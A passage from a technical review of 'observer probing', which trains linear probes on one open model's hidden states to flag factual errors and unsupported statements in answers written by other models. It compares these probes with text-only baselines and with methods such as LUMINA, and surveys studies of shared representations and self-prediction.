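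On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten tasks that Singh and colleagues kept out of training, their detectors had a balanced accuracy of 67.1% to 69.9%. MiniCheck, a 770M-parameter model that judges whether a document supports a statement, scored 75.0%. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to document length, since they cut every training document to 1,200 characters (roughly 200 words), while those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. They expect retraining on longer documents, which they had not yet done, to narrow the gap to one to three points.

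Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, tested a similar method on a newer closed model, GPT-4.1-mini. Their observer was Qwen3 0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba, and the task was to answer questions about companies' financial reports. They adapted ReDeEP's two scores. For each attention head, the first measures how similar the answer sentence is to the source sentence the head attends to most. The second measures how much each feed-forward block changes the predicted next word. They trained a classifier on these scores for Qwen's own answers, then applied it to GPT-4.1-mini's answers.

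The classifier had an F1 of 75.4 out of 100, and GPT-5 had 76.9 when the researchers asked it to judge the same answers. Based on the reported percentages, the classifier caught 78 of the 83 unsupported answers but wrongly flagged 46 sound ones, while GPT-5 caught 55 and wrongly flagged 5. Asking the 0.6B observer directly whether the answers were supported gave an F1 of 44.8.

Unlike the GPT-4 figure in Singh and colleagues' study, this result comes from a test on a closed model that contributed no training data. But Tan and colleagues relied on machine labels. They used LettuceDetect, an existing small language model trained on RAGTruth to mark unsupported words, to propose the labels, and kept an answer if at least one of two larger models agreed. They labeled the training answers in nearly the same way, so some of the classifier's high recall may come from learning what LettuceDetect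 tends to flag. GPT-5's lower recall may also include cases in which GPT-5 was right and the label was wrong.

### A linear probe trained on human labels

The Grounding Probe, by Rathmayr and colleagues, is much simpler and uses RAGTruth's human labels. As is usual in observer probing, it takes the hidden states of the answer's tokens from a layer near the middle and averages them into one vector h. Three further steps turn h into a score.

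1. Standardize every entry of h by subtracting its average over the training answers and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Reduce the result to 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training answers differ most and keeps the first 512.
3. Apply the linear probe formula to these 512 numbers, a method known as logistic regression.

The steps before the sigmoid use only multiplication and addition, so they combine into a single dot product with the original h. The observer's pass takes 60 to 198 milliseconds on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, and the probe then adds less than half a millisecond.

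On the 2,700 test answers, the AUROC was 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B as the observer, 0.884 with Qwen2.5 7B, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. The largest observer is almost five times the size of the smallest, but its AUROC was only 0.015 higher.

Averaging the hidden states worked much better than using a single token's hidden state. In a smaller trial on 5,000 training answers, averaged hidden states scored 0.733 to 0.803, depending on the observer, while the second-last token scored 0.632 to 0.703. The last token before the answer scored 0.52, close to guessing, as expected for a token that precedes the text being judged. Han and colleagues got good results from the last token of a claim, but their claims were single short sentences. A RAGTruth answer averages about 130 words and may have only one wrong word, and the hidden state at the end may contain little information about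 an early mistake.

Rathmayr and colleagues reduce the hidden states to 512 numbers to keep the probe from memorizing its training answers. The 14B observer's hidden states have 5,120 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can fit 15,090 training answers almost perfectly without learning a rule that works on new ones. Without the reduction, this probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training answers but only 0.801 on the test answers. The reduction raised the test score to 0.894. A stronger penalty on large weights works about as well. With the penalty tuned on the training data, probes on the full hidden states scored 0.886 to 0.900. Rathmayr and colleagues kept the reduction because it needs no tuning.

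Probes trained on labels for a different fault did much worse. Rathmayr and colleagues trained other probes on at least 100,000 answers to questions without source documents, each labeled as correct or incorrect. These probes scored only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, despite having far more training data. They were also trained without the reduction to 512 numbers and used observers with less precise weights, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But the result is consistent with factual errors and unsupported statements being different faults.

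### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on their own

The scores around 0.89 cover all six generators together. The table below gives the 14B observer's score for each generator. It also gives LettuceDetect's scores on the same answers and the result of averaging the two detectors' scores.

| Generator | Answers with an error | LettuceDetect | Probe | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
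| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Average of the six | – | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| All answers pooled | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |

The probe does worst on the two closed models. Its pooled score is also higher than the average of its six separate scores, because the generators differ so much in how often they make mistakes. A detector could reach an AUROC of 0.68 on the pooled test set without comparing any answer with its source, just by scoring open models' answers as more suspicious than OpenAI models' answers. Open models wrote 855 of the 943 answers with errors (91%) and only 945 of the 1,757 sound ones (54%), and for a score with just two values, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the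 difference between those shares. Within any one generator, this detector would give every answer the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

The type of task can inflate the score in the same way, even within one generator. Across all of RAGTruth, business descriptions make up 290 of GPT-4's 406 answers with errors but only 743 of its 2,559 answers without errors. A detector that flagged every business description would have an AUROC of about 0.71 on GPT-4's answers. The mix in the test set may be somewhat different, but the probe's 0.811 should be compared with about 0.71 rather than 0.5. Scoring GPT-4's summaries, descriptions and answers to questions separately would remove this effect, but the test set has only 42 GPT-4 answers with errors, so the separate scores would be very imprecise.

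Rathmayr and colleagues report results for each of the three tasks, pooling all the generators. For the 14B observer, the AUROC was 0.880 on business descriptions, 0.858 on questions and 0.838 on summaries. They also checked whether the probe was only picking out long answers, which have more room for mistakes. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but when they compared only answers of similar length, the probe's score fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

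An AUROC of 0.811 still leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. Among 1,000 GPT-4 answers, of which 93 contain an error, a threshold that catches half of the bad answers would also flag nearly 100 good ones. This estimate assumes that the scores of good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width.

### Leaving a generator out of training

All six generators also wrote answers in the training data, so the table doesn't show how the probe would perform on a model absent from that data. Rathmayr and colleagues tested this by retraining the probe without one generator's answers, while keeping the amount of training data the same. Averaged over the six generators, the AUROC rose by 0.002 to 0.004, depending on the observer.

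However, the training data still included the other five models' answers to the same questions, based on the same documents. The researchers therefore ran a stricter version that excluded all test questions and their documents from training. Removing the generator then lowered the AUROC by 0.003 on average, with changes for individual generators ranging from −0.018 to +0.013. Keeping the amount of data constant had also changed how many answers came from each of the other generators. In a third control, that change alone shifted the AUROC by only 0.001.

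Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar generator lowers the probe's performance by at most about 0.02. Their test was fairly mild, because GPT-3.5 stayed in the training data when they removed GPT-4, and two Llamas stayed when they removed the third. All six models date from 2023, and the held-out answers came from the same tasks and annotation project as the training answers. The controls suggest that the probe's weaker results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 aren't due to those models being absent from training, since including their answers hardly helps. Those models' errors may be harder to detect.

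### How much of the advantage comes from labels?

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The AUROC was 0.661 for Qwen2.5 3B, 0.728 for the 14B and 0.418 for Llama 3.1 8B, each at least 0.166 lower than the AUROC of the probe on the same model. They take this as evidence that the hidden states contain information that isn't reflected in the model's verdict.

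But Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, without examples or adjustments for each model, and they call all these scores lower bounds on what prompting could achieve. Llama's score of 0.418 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the prompt didn't suit it. The probe also learned from 15,090 labeled answers, while the prompted model was given none and wasn't told, for example, that a true detail counts as an error if the source doesn't mention it.

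An experiment by Niu and colleagues shows how much labels can matter. They had GPT-4 Turbo look for errors in the RAGTruth test answers. It caught 97.9% of the answers with errors, but fewer than half of the answers it flagged had one, for an F1 of 63.4. Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, reached an F1 of 78.7 after they trained it on RAGTruth's labels to mark errors. GPT-4 Turbo was probably at least as good at understanding the documents, but it was far stricter than the annotators.

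LettuceDetect is a fairer comparison than prompting because it was trained on the same labels as the Grounding Probe. Two of its developers also worked on the probe. It has only 396 million parameters, and training adjusted all of them, whereas the probe leaves its observer model unchanged. The probe's lead in pooled AUROC is 0.030 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.045), much smaller than its lead over prompting. At a threshold of 0.5, LettuceDetect has the higher F1, 0.792 against the probe's 0.763. The probe's AUROC lead is larger on answers by GPT-4 (0.044) and GPT-3.5 (0.093), but those answers contain so few errors that the size of the lead is uncertain.

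The two detectors seem to catch different mistakes. LettuceDetect is slightly better on business descriptions, where a wrong word often conflicts with a specific field in the record. The probe is better by 0.092 on summaries, which tend to reword their sources more. A weighted average of their scores raises the AUROC on GPT-4's answers to 0.872, with a 95% interval of 0.807 to 0.930. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weights using the test answers, but equal weights do almost as well in the pooled results.

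On the same answers, MiniCheck's pooled AUROC was only 0.663, far below the probe's, although MiniCheck had beaten all of Singh and colleagues' detectors on LLM-AggreFact. The two comparisons used different detectors, so their results don't contradict each other. But Rathmayr and colleagues trained and tested their probe on answers from the same collection, an advantage MiniCheck lacked. On HaluEval, another collection, the probes still performed well on questions but lost accuracy on dialogue and summaries.

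### Comparison with the generator's own internals

Rathmayr and colleagues overlooked earlier uses of a separate observer in *A Single Direction of Truth* and in work by Yeh and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues. They describe LUMINA, the method from Yeh and colleagues, as needing the generator's internals. Rathmayr and colleagues' own study added a linear probe trained and tested on human-labeled errors that models had made by accident, with separate results for each generator and controls that left one generator out.

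LUMINA requires no training. It runs the answer through a model twice, once with the real documents and once with random ones, and measures how much the predicted next words change. A large change means that the model is relying on the documents. It also measures how late in the layers the model arrives at its final prediction, which Yeh and colleagues take as a sign that it is drawing on stored knowledge. The score for each token is

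score = 0.5 × (use of stored knowledge) − 0.5 × (use of the documents)

and the answer's score is the average over its tokens. In their main tests, Yeh and colleagues had each open model score its own answers. They also had six open models score answers by other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that two of the Llamas performed steadily whoever had written the answer. They published those results only as a chart.

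Rathmayr and colleagues compare their probe's average of 0.818 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with an AUROC of 0.857 for LUMINA, which they say comes from the same two models. They conclude that the probe has no advantage in accuracy. But in Yeh and colleagues' results, 0.857 is the score of Llama 2 13B on its own answers, and the matching figure for the probe is 0.916.

The table below compares the methods on the three generators that both studies cover, apparently using the same 450 test answers for each. The last three columns show results from Yeh and colleagues for methods that use the generator's own internals.

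| Generator | Grounding Probe (14B observer) | LUMINA | ReDeEP | Azaria and Mitchell's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.842 | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.651 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.916 | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.834 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.886 | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.807 |

The observer probe does best in every row, so a detector without access to the generator can compete with published methods that have it. This doesn't show that the generator's own hidden states are less informative, because the probe used a newer and larger model than any of the three generators, and LUMINA used no labels. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier used labels, but it took the hidden state of a single token, which also worked poorly in Rathmayr and colleagues' trials. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't apply their own method to a generator's hidden states, which would have been a more direct test.

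Some of the remaining errors may come from incorrect labels in RAGTruth. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 examine 50 of LUMINA's false alarms and 50 of its misses, and it attributed 32% of the false alarms and 16% of the misses to incorrect labels. GPT-5 can be wrong, but Yeh and colleagues had found similar cases by hand, including an invented restaurant menu that the annotators had overlooked. Incorrect labels matter most for the closed models, because the test set has only 42 GPT-4 answers marked as containing errors, and a few wrong labels could noticeably change the AUROC.

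## Why can one model's hidden states reveal errors in another model's text?

A probe trained on an open model's hidden states can rank some true claims above false ones, and some supported answers above unsupported ones, even when a closed model wrote the text. There are at least four possible explanations, and several may hold at once. The probe may react to wording that tends to accompany errors. The open model may have learned facts in training that conflict with a false claim. If the input includes source documents, the open model may compare the answer with them. Finally, all capable language models may represent truth in much the same way, so that the pattern that marks a false statement inside GPT also marks it inside Llama.

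| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Cues in the wording | A classifier that gets only the words does about as well as the probe |
| The observer's knowledge | The probe works on facts the observer learned and does little better than wording on the rest |
| Comparison with the source | The probe fails when someone removes the source or swaps in another |
| A shared representation of truth | The hidden states of different models separate true from false statements in matching ways |

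An outsider can test the predictions about wording, knowledge and sources on a closed model, because those tests require only the model's text and an observer model. But testing for a shared representation requires hidden states from both models.

### What the wording alone can predict

A probe can exploit shortcuts, such as flagging every award in a biography. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes measuring these shortcuts by testing how well the text alone predicts the labels, and calls the result a floor. For true and false statements, the procedure has three steps.

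1. Describe each statement by its words, pairs of words and runs of two to four characters, with more weight on those that occur in few statements.
2. Train several ordinary classifiers on these descriptions, using the same training statements and labels as the probe.
3. Pick the classifier that does best on held-back training statements and score it once on the probe's test statements.

No language model takes part, so the classifier has no knowledge of the world beyond what the labels teach it. Garg then calculates how much of the room above the floor the probe covers:

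share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score the full input allows. Garg couldn't estimate it for truth and set it to 1.

The test cases come from a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark, who reported that linear probes could separate true from false statements in Llama 2. They trained each probe on one kind of statement and tested it on another. The table gives accuracy, where guessing would score 0.50.

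| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City locations, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City locations | Negated city locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" comparisons | "Smaller than" comparisons | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

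Probes trained on number comparisons scored 0.97 when tested on translations. That is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the possible improvement over the floor of 0.49. The words in a number comparison are useless for judging a translation, so the hidden states must have contributed something.

Scores on the number comparisons are much less informative. The word classifier reached an accuracy of 0.99 when trained and tested on "larger than" statements, and 0.97 on "smaller than" statements, without doing any arithmetic. It can learn patterns from the labels. For example, a "larger than" statement that ends in "ninety-eight" is nearly always false if the other number also has two digits. A probe's accuracy of 0.99 on these statements would therefore be almost no evidence of how the model represents truth.

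In the last row of the table, the word classifier got every test statement wrong because the numbers that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than" statement false. The 13B probe got 93% of them wrong, which suggests that it too had mostly learned which number came first. Training on both kinds of comparison makes that pattern useless, which probably explains why the probes in the first row learned something more general.

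Garg also found a case in which hidden states added almost nothing. In 2024, Chen and colleagues read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2 Chat's hidden states with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The word classifier's floors were 0.92 to 0.98, and every probe score was within the margin of error of its floor. GPT-3.5 and Llama had written the conversations while playing users with those attributes, and they made the attributes obvious. When Garg trained the word classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg concludes that the classifier had relied partly on the writing model's style. A probe trained on one model's text could also come to depend on that model's style.

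The truth results come from short, tidy statements that researchers compiled, not from a closed model's writing. A classifier based on word counts is also weak, and Garg notes that a stronger one could raise the floors. But the method needs only the texts, the labels and the split between training and test data, so anyone with those could apply it to observer probing.

Comparing the biography results with a baseline that uses only the wording of the claims could change their meaning considerably. If that baseline had an AUROC of 0.62 on GPT-4o-mini's claims, the 405B observer's 0.708 would cover 23% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1, and the 3B observer's 0.625 would cover about 1%. If the baseline did no better than chance (0.5), the 405B observer would cover 42% of the gap.

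### What the observer learned in training

If GPT-4o-mini gives the wrong birthplace for an obscure Estonian botanist, the hidden states of an observer model that learned the right one in training may show the conflict. An observer that never encountered the botanist in training has no knowledge that conflicts with the claim.

Its hidden states might still help. They may reflect that Lima is an odd birthplace for someone with an Estonian name, or that the sentence would fit almost any scientist. They may also reflect that the name is unfamiliar, which would be a useful warning if generators make more mistakes about obscure people. But unfamiliarity would make true claims about the botanist look as suspicious as false ones, so comparing true and false claims about the same person would separate knowledge of the facts from a general response to obscure names.

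The translation results are good evidence that probes can draw on a model's knowledge. A probe can't learn what a Spanish word means from number comparisons, so Llama must have learned that in its own training. Garg's results on geography may show what happens when a model knows less. Gurnee and Tegmark had trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama 2's hidden states. For places around the world, the 7B model's probe explained 88% of the variation in coordinates, compared with 61% for the spelling of the names alone. For places within New York City, the probe explained 22%, compared with 33% for spelling. The 7B model may have learned too little about the city's smaller landmarks for its hidden states to add anything, although Garg didn't test that explanation.

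A knowledge account seems to have trouble with one of Han and colleagues' results, in which a 3B Llama judged a 405B Llama's claims with an AUROC of 0.70. It is hard to see how the small model would know the right answer when a much larger one got it wrong. But it doesn't need to. Suppose the observer recognizes 40% of the true claims and gives every other claim, true or false, the same lower score. In a random pair of one true and one false claim, the true one wins 40% of the time and ties the other 60%. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

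0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

An observer could reach that score by recognizing familiar true claims, without identifying any errors. If so, its low scores would mean "unfamiliar" more than "false", and it would do worst on obscure but correct claims.

More knowledge could also explain why larger observers did better on GPT-4o-mini's claims, but those observers also had more training data. Researchers could test this more directly by asking the observer a question such as "Where was this person born?" several times, without showing it the claim. They could then sort the claims by whether the observer usually answered correctly, and compute the probe's AUROC and the wording floor for each group. If knowledge is responsible, the probe should clearly beat the floor only in the group where the observer usually answered correctly. Han and colleagues report their results by observer and generator, which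 doesn't separate these groups.

The most plausible explanation is that the observer detects factual errors using both its own knowledge and cues in the wording. The translation results show that knowledge can contribute a great deal when the facts are common. Wording could contribute much more in biographies of less famous people, but the AUROCs alone can't establish how much more.

### What the observer can compare with the source

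To check an answer against a document, an observer has to process both texts well enough for their disagreement to affect its hidden states. It doesn't need to have learned the facts beforehand. This would explain why a 3B observer did almost as well as a 14B one on RAGTruth, since even small models can follow a short passage.

The probed model seems to need some reading ability. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, a probe on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.78 on altered news summaries, about the same as counting shared words. A probe on one of Gemma 2 9B's middle layers reached 0.98.

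The study's short stories are a better test of whether the probe relies on comparing a text with its source than the news summaries are, because an ending can contradict the story without introducing new names or details. Checking whether the names in the ending occurred in the story gave an F1 of 0.55. Lookback Lens, which measures how much the model attends to the story, scored 0.48. The probe scored 0.75, which suggests that it picked up contradictions these simpler checks missed.

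None of the study's four baselines was a classifier trained only on the text of the ending or summary sentence. This is a serious omission for the news summaries, because only the instructions for correct sentences asked GPT-4.1-mini to be concise. A text-only classifier might tell correct and incorrect sentences apart without using the article, for instance by their length.

Changing the source while keeping the answer fixed would rule out such shortcuts. CH-Wang and colleagues already edit sources this way, as in the Elvis example. If each answer appears once with each label, a classifier that sees only the answer can't beat 0.50, so any success must come from the relation between the answer and the source. Another check would replace the documents with random ones, as LUMINA does. A probe that relies on comparison should then fail to rank the answers, while one that relies on wording should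 perform about as well as before.

*A Single Direction of Truth* also traced which parts of the observer affected the probe's score. The method multiplies a component's output by the score's sensitivity to small changes in that output. For a probe at layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B, the feed-forward blocks in layers 7 and 8 pushed the score toward "unsupported", and the block in layer 9 pushed it the other way. This pattern held for both sets of news summaries and for the stories. No attention head stood out consistently.

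Attention still matters, because it is the only way information from the source can reach the answer's tokens. The relevant information may pass through different heads in different texts, and feed-forward blocks may then turn it into the signal the probe uses. In Singh and colleagues' detector, by contrast, attention measurements were the most useful.

The best explanation for why an observer model's hidden states reveal unsupported statements in another model's text is that the observer compares the text with the source. The input contains the evidence, small observers do well, and the probe still beats simple measures of overlap on logical contradictions. Wording and task type probably raise the scores too, although answer length seems to matter little.

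### Does every model represent truth in the same way?

Han and colleagues take their results on closed models as evidence that representations of factuality are fairly universal, and suggest this is because the models' training data overlap.

That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the experiment, because the researchers trained and used each probe on the same observer's hidden states. GPT-4o-mini supplied only sentences, so the result would be the same even if it represented truth completely differently or not at all.

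The experiment shows that probes can predict factual errors from the hidden states of several open models. We would expect this whether the models share a representation of truth or each learned many of the same facts and stored them in its own way.

To show that models share a representation, researchers have to compare the hidden states of at least two models. One method is model stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another with a simple learned map. If the combined model still performs well, the map can convert the first model's hidden states into a form the second can use. Testing whether a classifier transfers between open models would be more specific to truth, because it checks whether a direction that separates true from false in one model also does so in another.

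Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for shared representations in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even on different media are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. In this analogy, images and texts are like shadows of the same world, and models trained on enough of them learn similar representations of that world. One reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general models have fewer ways to differ.

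Since two models' hidden states can have different lengths, Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each model treats as similar. For each input, they find its k nearest neighbors in each model and calculate

overlap = (neighbors the two models have in common) / k

and average this over all inputs. If k is 10 and the two lists share four items, the overlap is 0.4. Using Wikipedia images and their captions, they found that language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbors in common with vision models. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were also more alike.

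*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in another, and gives 1 when the two sets match up to scale. Its score for unrelated data rises with the number of dimensions in the hidden states. Many studies also report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck.

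To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image and recomputed the scores, again choosing the best layers. They then counted only the part of the real score above a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeded. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbor overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but that little evidence shows them converging on the same overall arrangement.

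The correction may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the chance level of the best match among layers can grow with model size, so subtracting it can hide growing similarity. On the first LLaMA models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared models at a fixed middle layer or at the last layer, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the same overall arrangement. They also found a problem with neighbor overlap, which tends to fall as researchers add inputs, because the ten nearest neighbors are then closer together and harder to match across models.

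These tests compare language models with models of images. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of 1.5B to 72B parameters with one another, which is closer to observer probing. Trained models had a CKA of 0.612, while untrained models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864. A high CKA between two language models can therefore come from their similar design, without any shared knowledge of the world.

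Even strong evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis wouldn't show that models represent truth in the same way. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" have almost the same words and topic, so two models could both place them close together but represent the difference in truth in unrelated ways. Two models might also share a truth direction but differ in most other respects. A useful test would give both models matched pairs of true and false statements on many topics, then check whether the difference within each pair corresponds across the models. Marks and Tegmark's probes worked across topics within a single Llama model, which is evidence that the model has a fairly general truth signal but doesn't show whether GPT has the same one.

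## What does the writing model's own hidden state contain that a reader cannot recover?

An observer's hidden states depend only on the text it receives, so they can't contain anything about the generator that the text leaves out. The observer therefore can't recover some properties, such as whether a correct answer was a guess. For factual errors, studies that compare a model's own predictions or hidden states with another model's have mostly found small differences, largely because models tend to fail on the same questions.

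### Identical texts get identical scores

Let t stand for everything the observer receives, including the question, any source documents and the finished answer. The observer's hidden states are a function of that input, R(t), so the probe's score is

s(t) = sigmoid(w·R(t) + b)

Two cases with the same text t get the same score, whatever happened inside the models that wrote them. A larger observer or a more complex classifier wouldn't change this, because its output would still depend only on t.

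Suppose someone asks two models when Bell Labs first demonstrated a transistor, and both correctly answer "1947". Model A learned the date in training and gives it every time. Model B learned only that it happened in the late 1940s, and gives 1947 in about a third of its attempts. A probe on the models' own hidden states might separate the guess from the remembered date, but a reader who sees only the answer can't. Across many such pairs, the reader would give the guesses and the remembered answers the same scores, so the AUROC for detecting guesses would be 0.5.

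Losing the information that only the writing model's hidden state contains does no harm if the probe is meant to detect factual errors or unsupported statements, because identical answers should then get the same score. The loss matters for labels that describe the writing model itself, such as whether it was uncertain or lying.

Even for those labels, an observer can get a good AUROC on a mixed set of questions. Suppose 100 models correctly answer a question about a famous date, 10 of them by guessing, and 100 correctly answer one about an obscure date, 70 of them by guessing. An observer gives every answer to the obscure question the same "guess" score, and every answer to the famous one the same lower score. Of the 9,600 pairs of a guess and a remembered answer, this puts 6,300 in the right order and 300 in the wrong order, and 3,000 tie. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.81, although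 the observer can't tell guesses from remembered answers on either question.

The generator's hidden states are also a function of its complete prompt and the tokens so far. If one known model wrote all the answers and the observer receives its complete prompts, identical texts always come with identical generator states, so the strict limit disappears. An outsider still can't compute those states. With enough labeled examples, a probe could learn that this generator often guesses at dates in the history of electronics, but it would have more trouble with an isolated fact that the generator hadn't learned. The strict limit applies again when the answers come from several unnamed models, or when the generator had instructions or reasoning that the observer doesn't receive.

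### Early tests of self-prediction

The generator's hidden states can help detect factual errors indirectly, because they can indicate whether the model is guessing or remembering a fact, and guesses are more likely to be wrong. Researchers measure this help by comparing how well a model predicts its own mistakes with how well an outsider predicts them.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022) trained models to estimate, from a question alone, how often their own answers would be correct. Such a model might learn only how hard questions are in general, so the researchers compared two models of roughly equal ability with different training data. Each was "somewhat better" at predicting how often its own answers would be correct than how often the other's would be.

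*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cautions that an advantage like this may come from differences between the two models rather than from introspection. The distinction matters less for observer probing, because if a generator's hidden states predict its errors better than another model's do, for any reason, an outsider without access to them is at a disadvantage in predicting those errors.

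*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies a stricter test to sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Another model receives the same prompt and the resulting sentence. If the original model has access to its own state, it should judge its own temperature better than the other model can.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behavior. According to *Masked by Consensus* (2026), by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, these models predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models did, but the advantage was often limited to simple settings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage when Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model trained on data about itself and on data about the other, and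 each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

### Probes on a model's own hidden states and on another's

Ashuach and colleagues made the comparison with linear probes. They gave each question to a generator and to other models, and took each model's hidden state at the last token of the question, before any answer existed. They trained a separate probe on each model's hidden states to predict whether the generator would answer correctly. All the probes for a generator had the same labels, so they differed only in which model's hidden states they used.

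On the full test sets, the generator's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math problems, so a probe on Llama's hidden states could predict Qwen's mistakes fairly well by predicting Llama's. To remove this overlap, the researchers also tested the same probes on only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't.

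The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the generator's own hidden states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's hidden states, averaged over layers. TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual recall, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

| Generator | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disputed | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disputed | MATH, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
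| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On the full factual sets, only Gemma's own hidden states had an advantage. They were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' mistakes, so Gemma may simply represent question difficulty better. On disputed factual questions, every model's own hidden states had a small advantage, and the differences in the table are statistically significant. The advantage was less consistent on Mintaka, a third factual collection.

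The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the model, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers reflect whether the model has retrieved the fact from memory. They found no such pattern in mathematics, where difficulty may depend more on the structure of the problem than on what the model has memorized.

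The advantage is small partly because even the generator's own hidden states contain little information about disputed questions. The study also reports each gap as a percentage of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score, so the AUROCs can be approximated. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the probes on the generators' own hidden states scored about 0.71 to 0.80 on all questions but only about 0.49 to 0.57 on disputed ones, or 0.53 to 0.61 with the best layer. These probes therefore seem to detect mostly difficulty that the models share. Much of the predictive power remained when the researchers reduced the factual questions to names and nouns, which suggests that familiarity with the subject plays a large part.

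Testing on disputed questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On the full set, if Llama's hidden states show that Llama can answer a question, that is a reason to expect that Qwen can too. On disputed questions, Qwen is wrong whenever Llama is right, so the same signal supports the wrong prediction. Some of the gap may come from this reversal rather than from extra information in the generator's hidden states. An observer in ordinary use would face a mixture of questions, so the results on the full sets are a better guide to how the outside probe would perform there.

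These results cover only part of observer probing, because the probes were not given an answer. A generator's hidden states might show more uncertainty while it writes "1947" than they do at the end of the question. An observer that receives "1947" could compare that answer with what it learned in training.

### When the predictor also has the answer

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, predicted whether a model's answers were correct, both with and without the answer as input. They fine-tuned whole language models instead of fitting probes, training on about 10,000 labeled answers from a target model and testing on about 3,500 more. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, but the target models answered in free text. The table gives the AUROC for these predictions.

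| Model that answered | Model that predicted | From the question alone | From question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama's answers much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the MMLU questions right, compared with 78.3% for Llama.

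Comparing the average of the two self-predictions with the average of the two cross-predictions cancels the general strength of each predictor. Self-prediction is better by about 0.01 when based on the question alone, both for this pair and for a smaller pair, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It is worse by about 0.015 for both pairs when the answer is included. The tables give no margins of error, and differences this small could be due to chance. If the models have any special information about their own errors, it matters less here than general knowledge.

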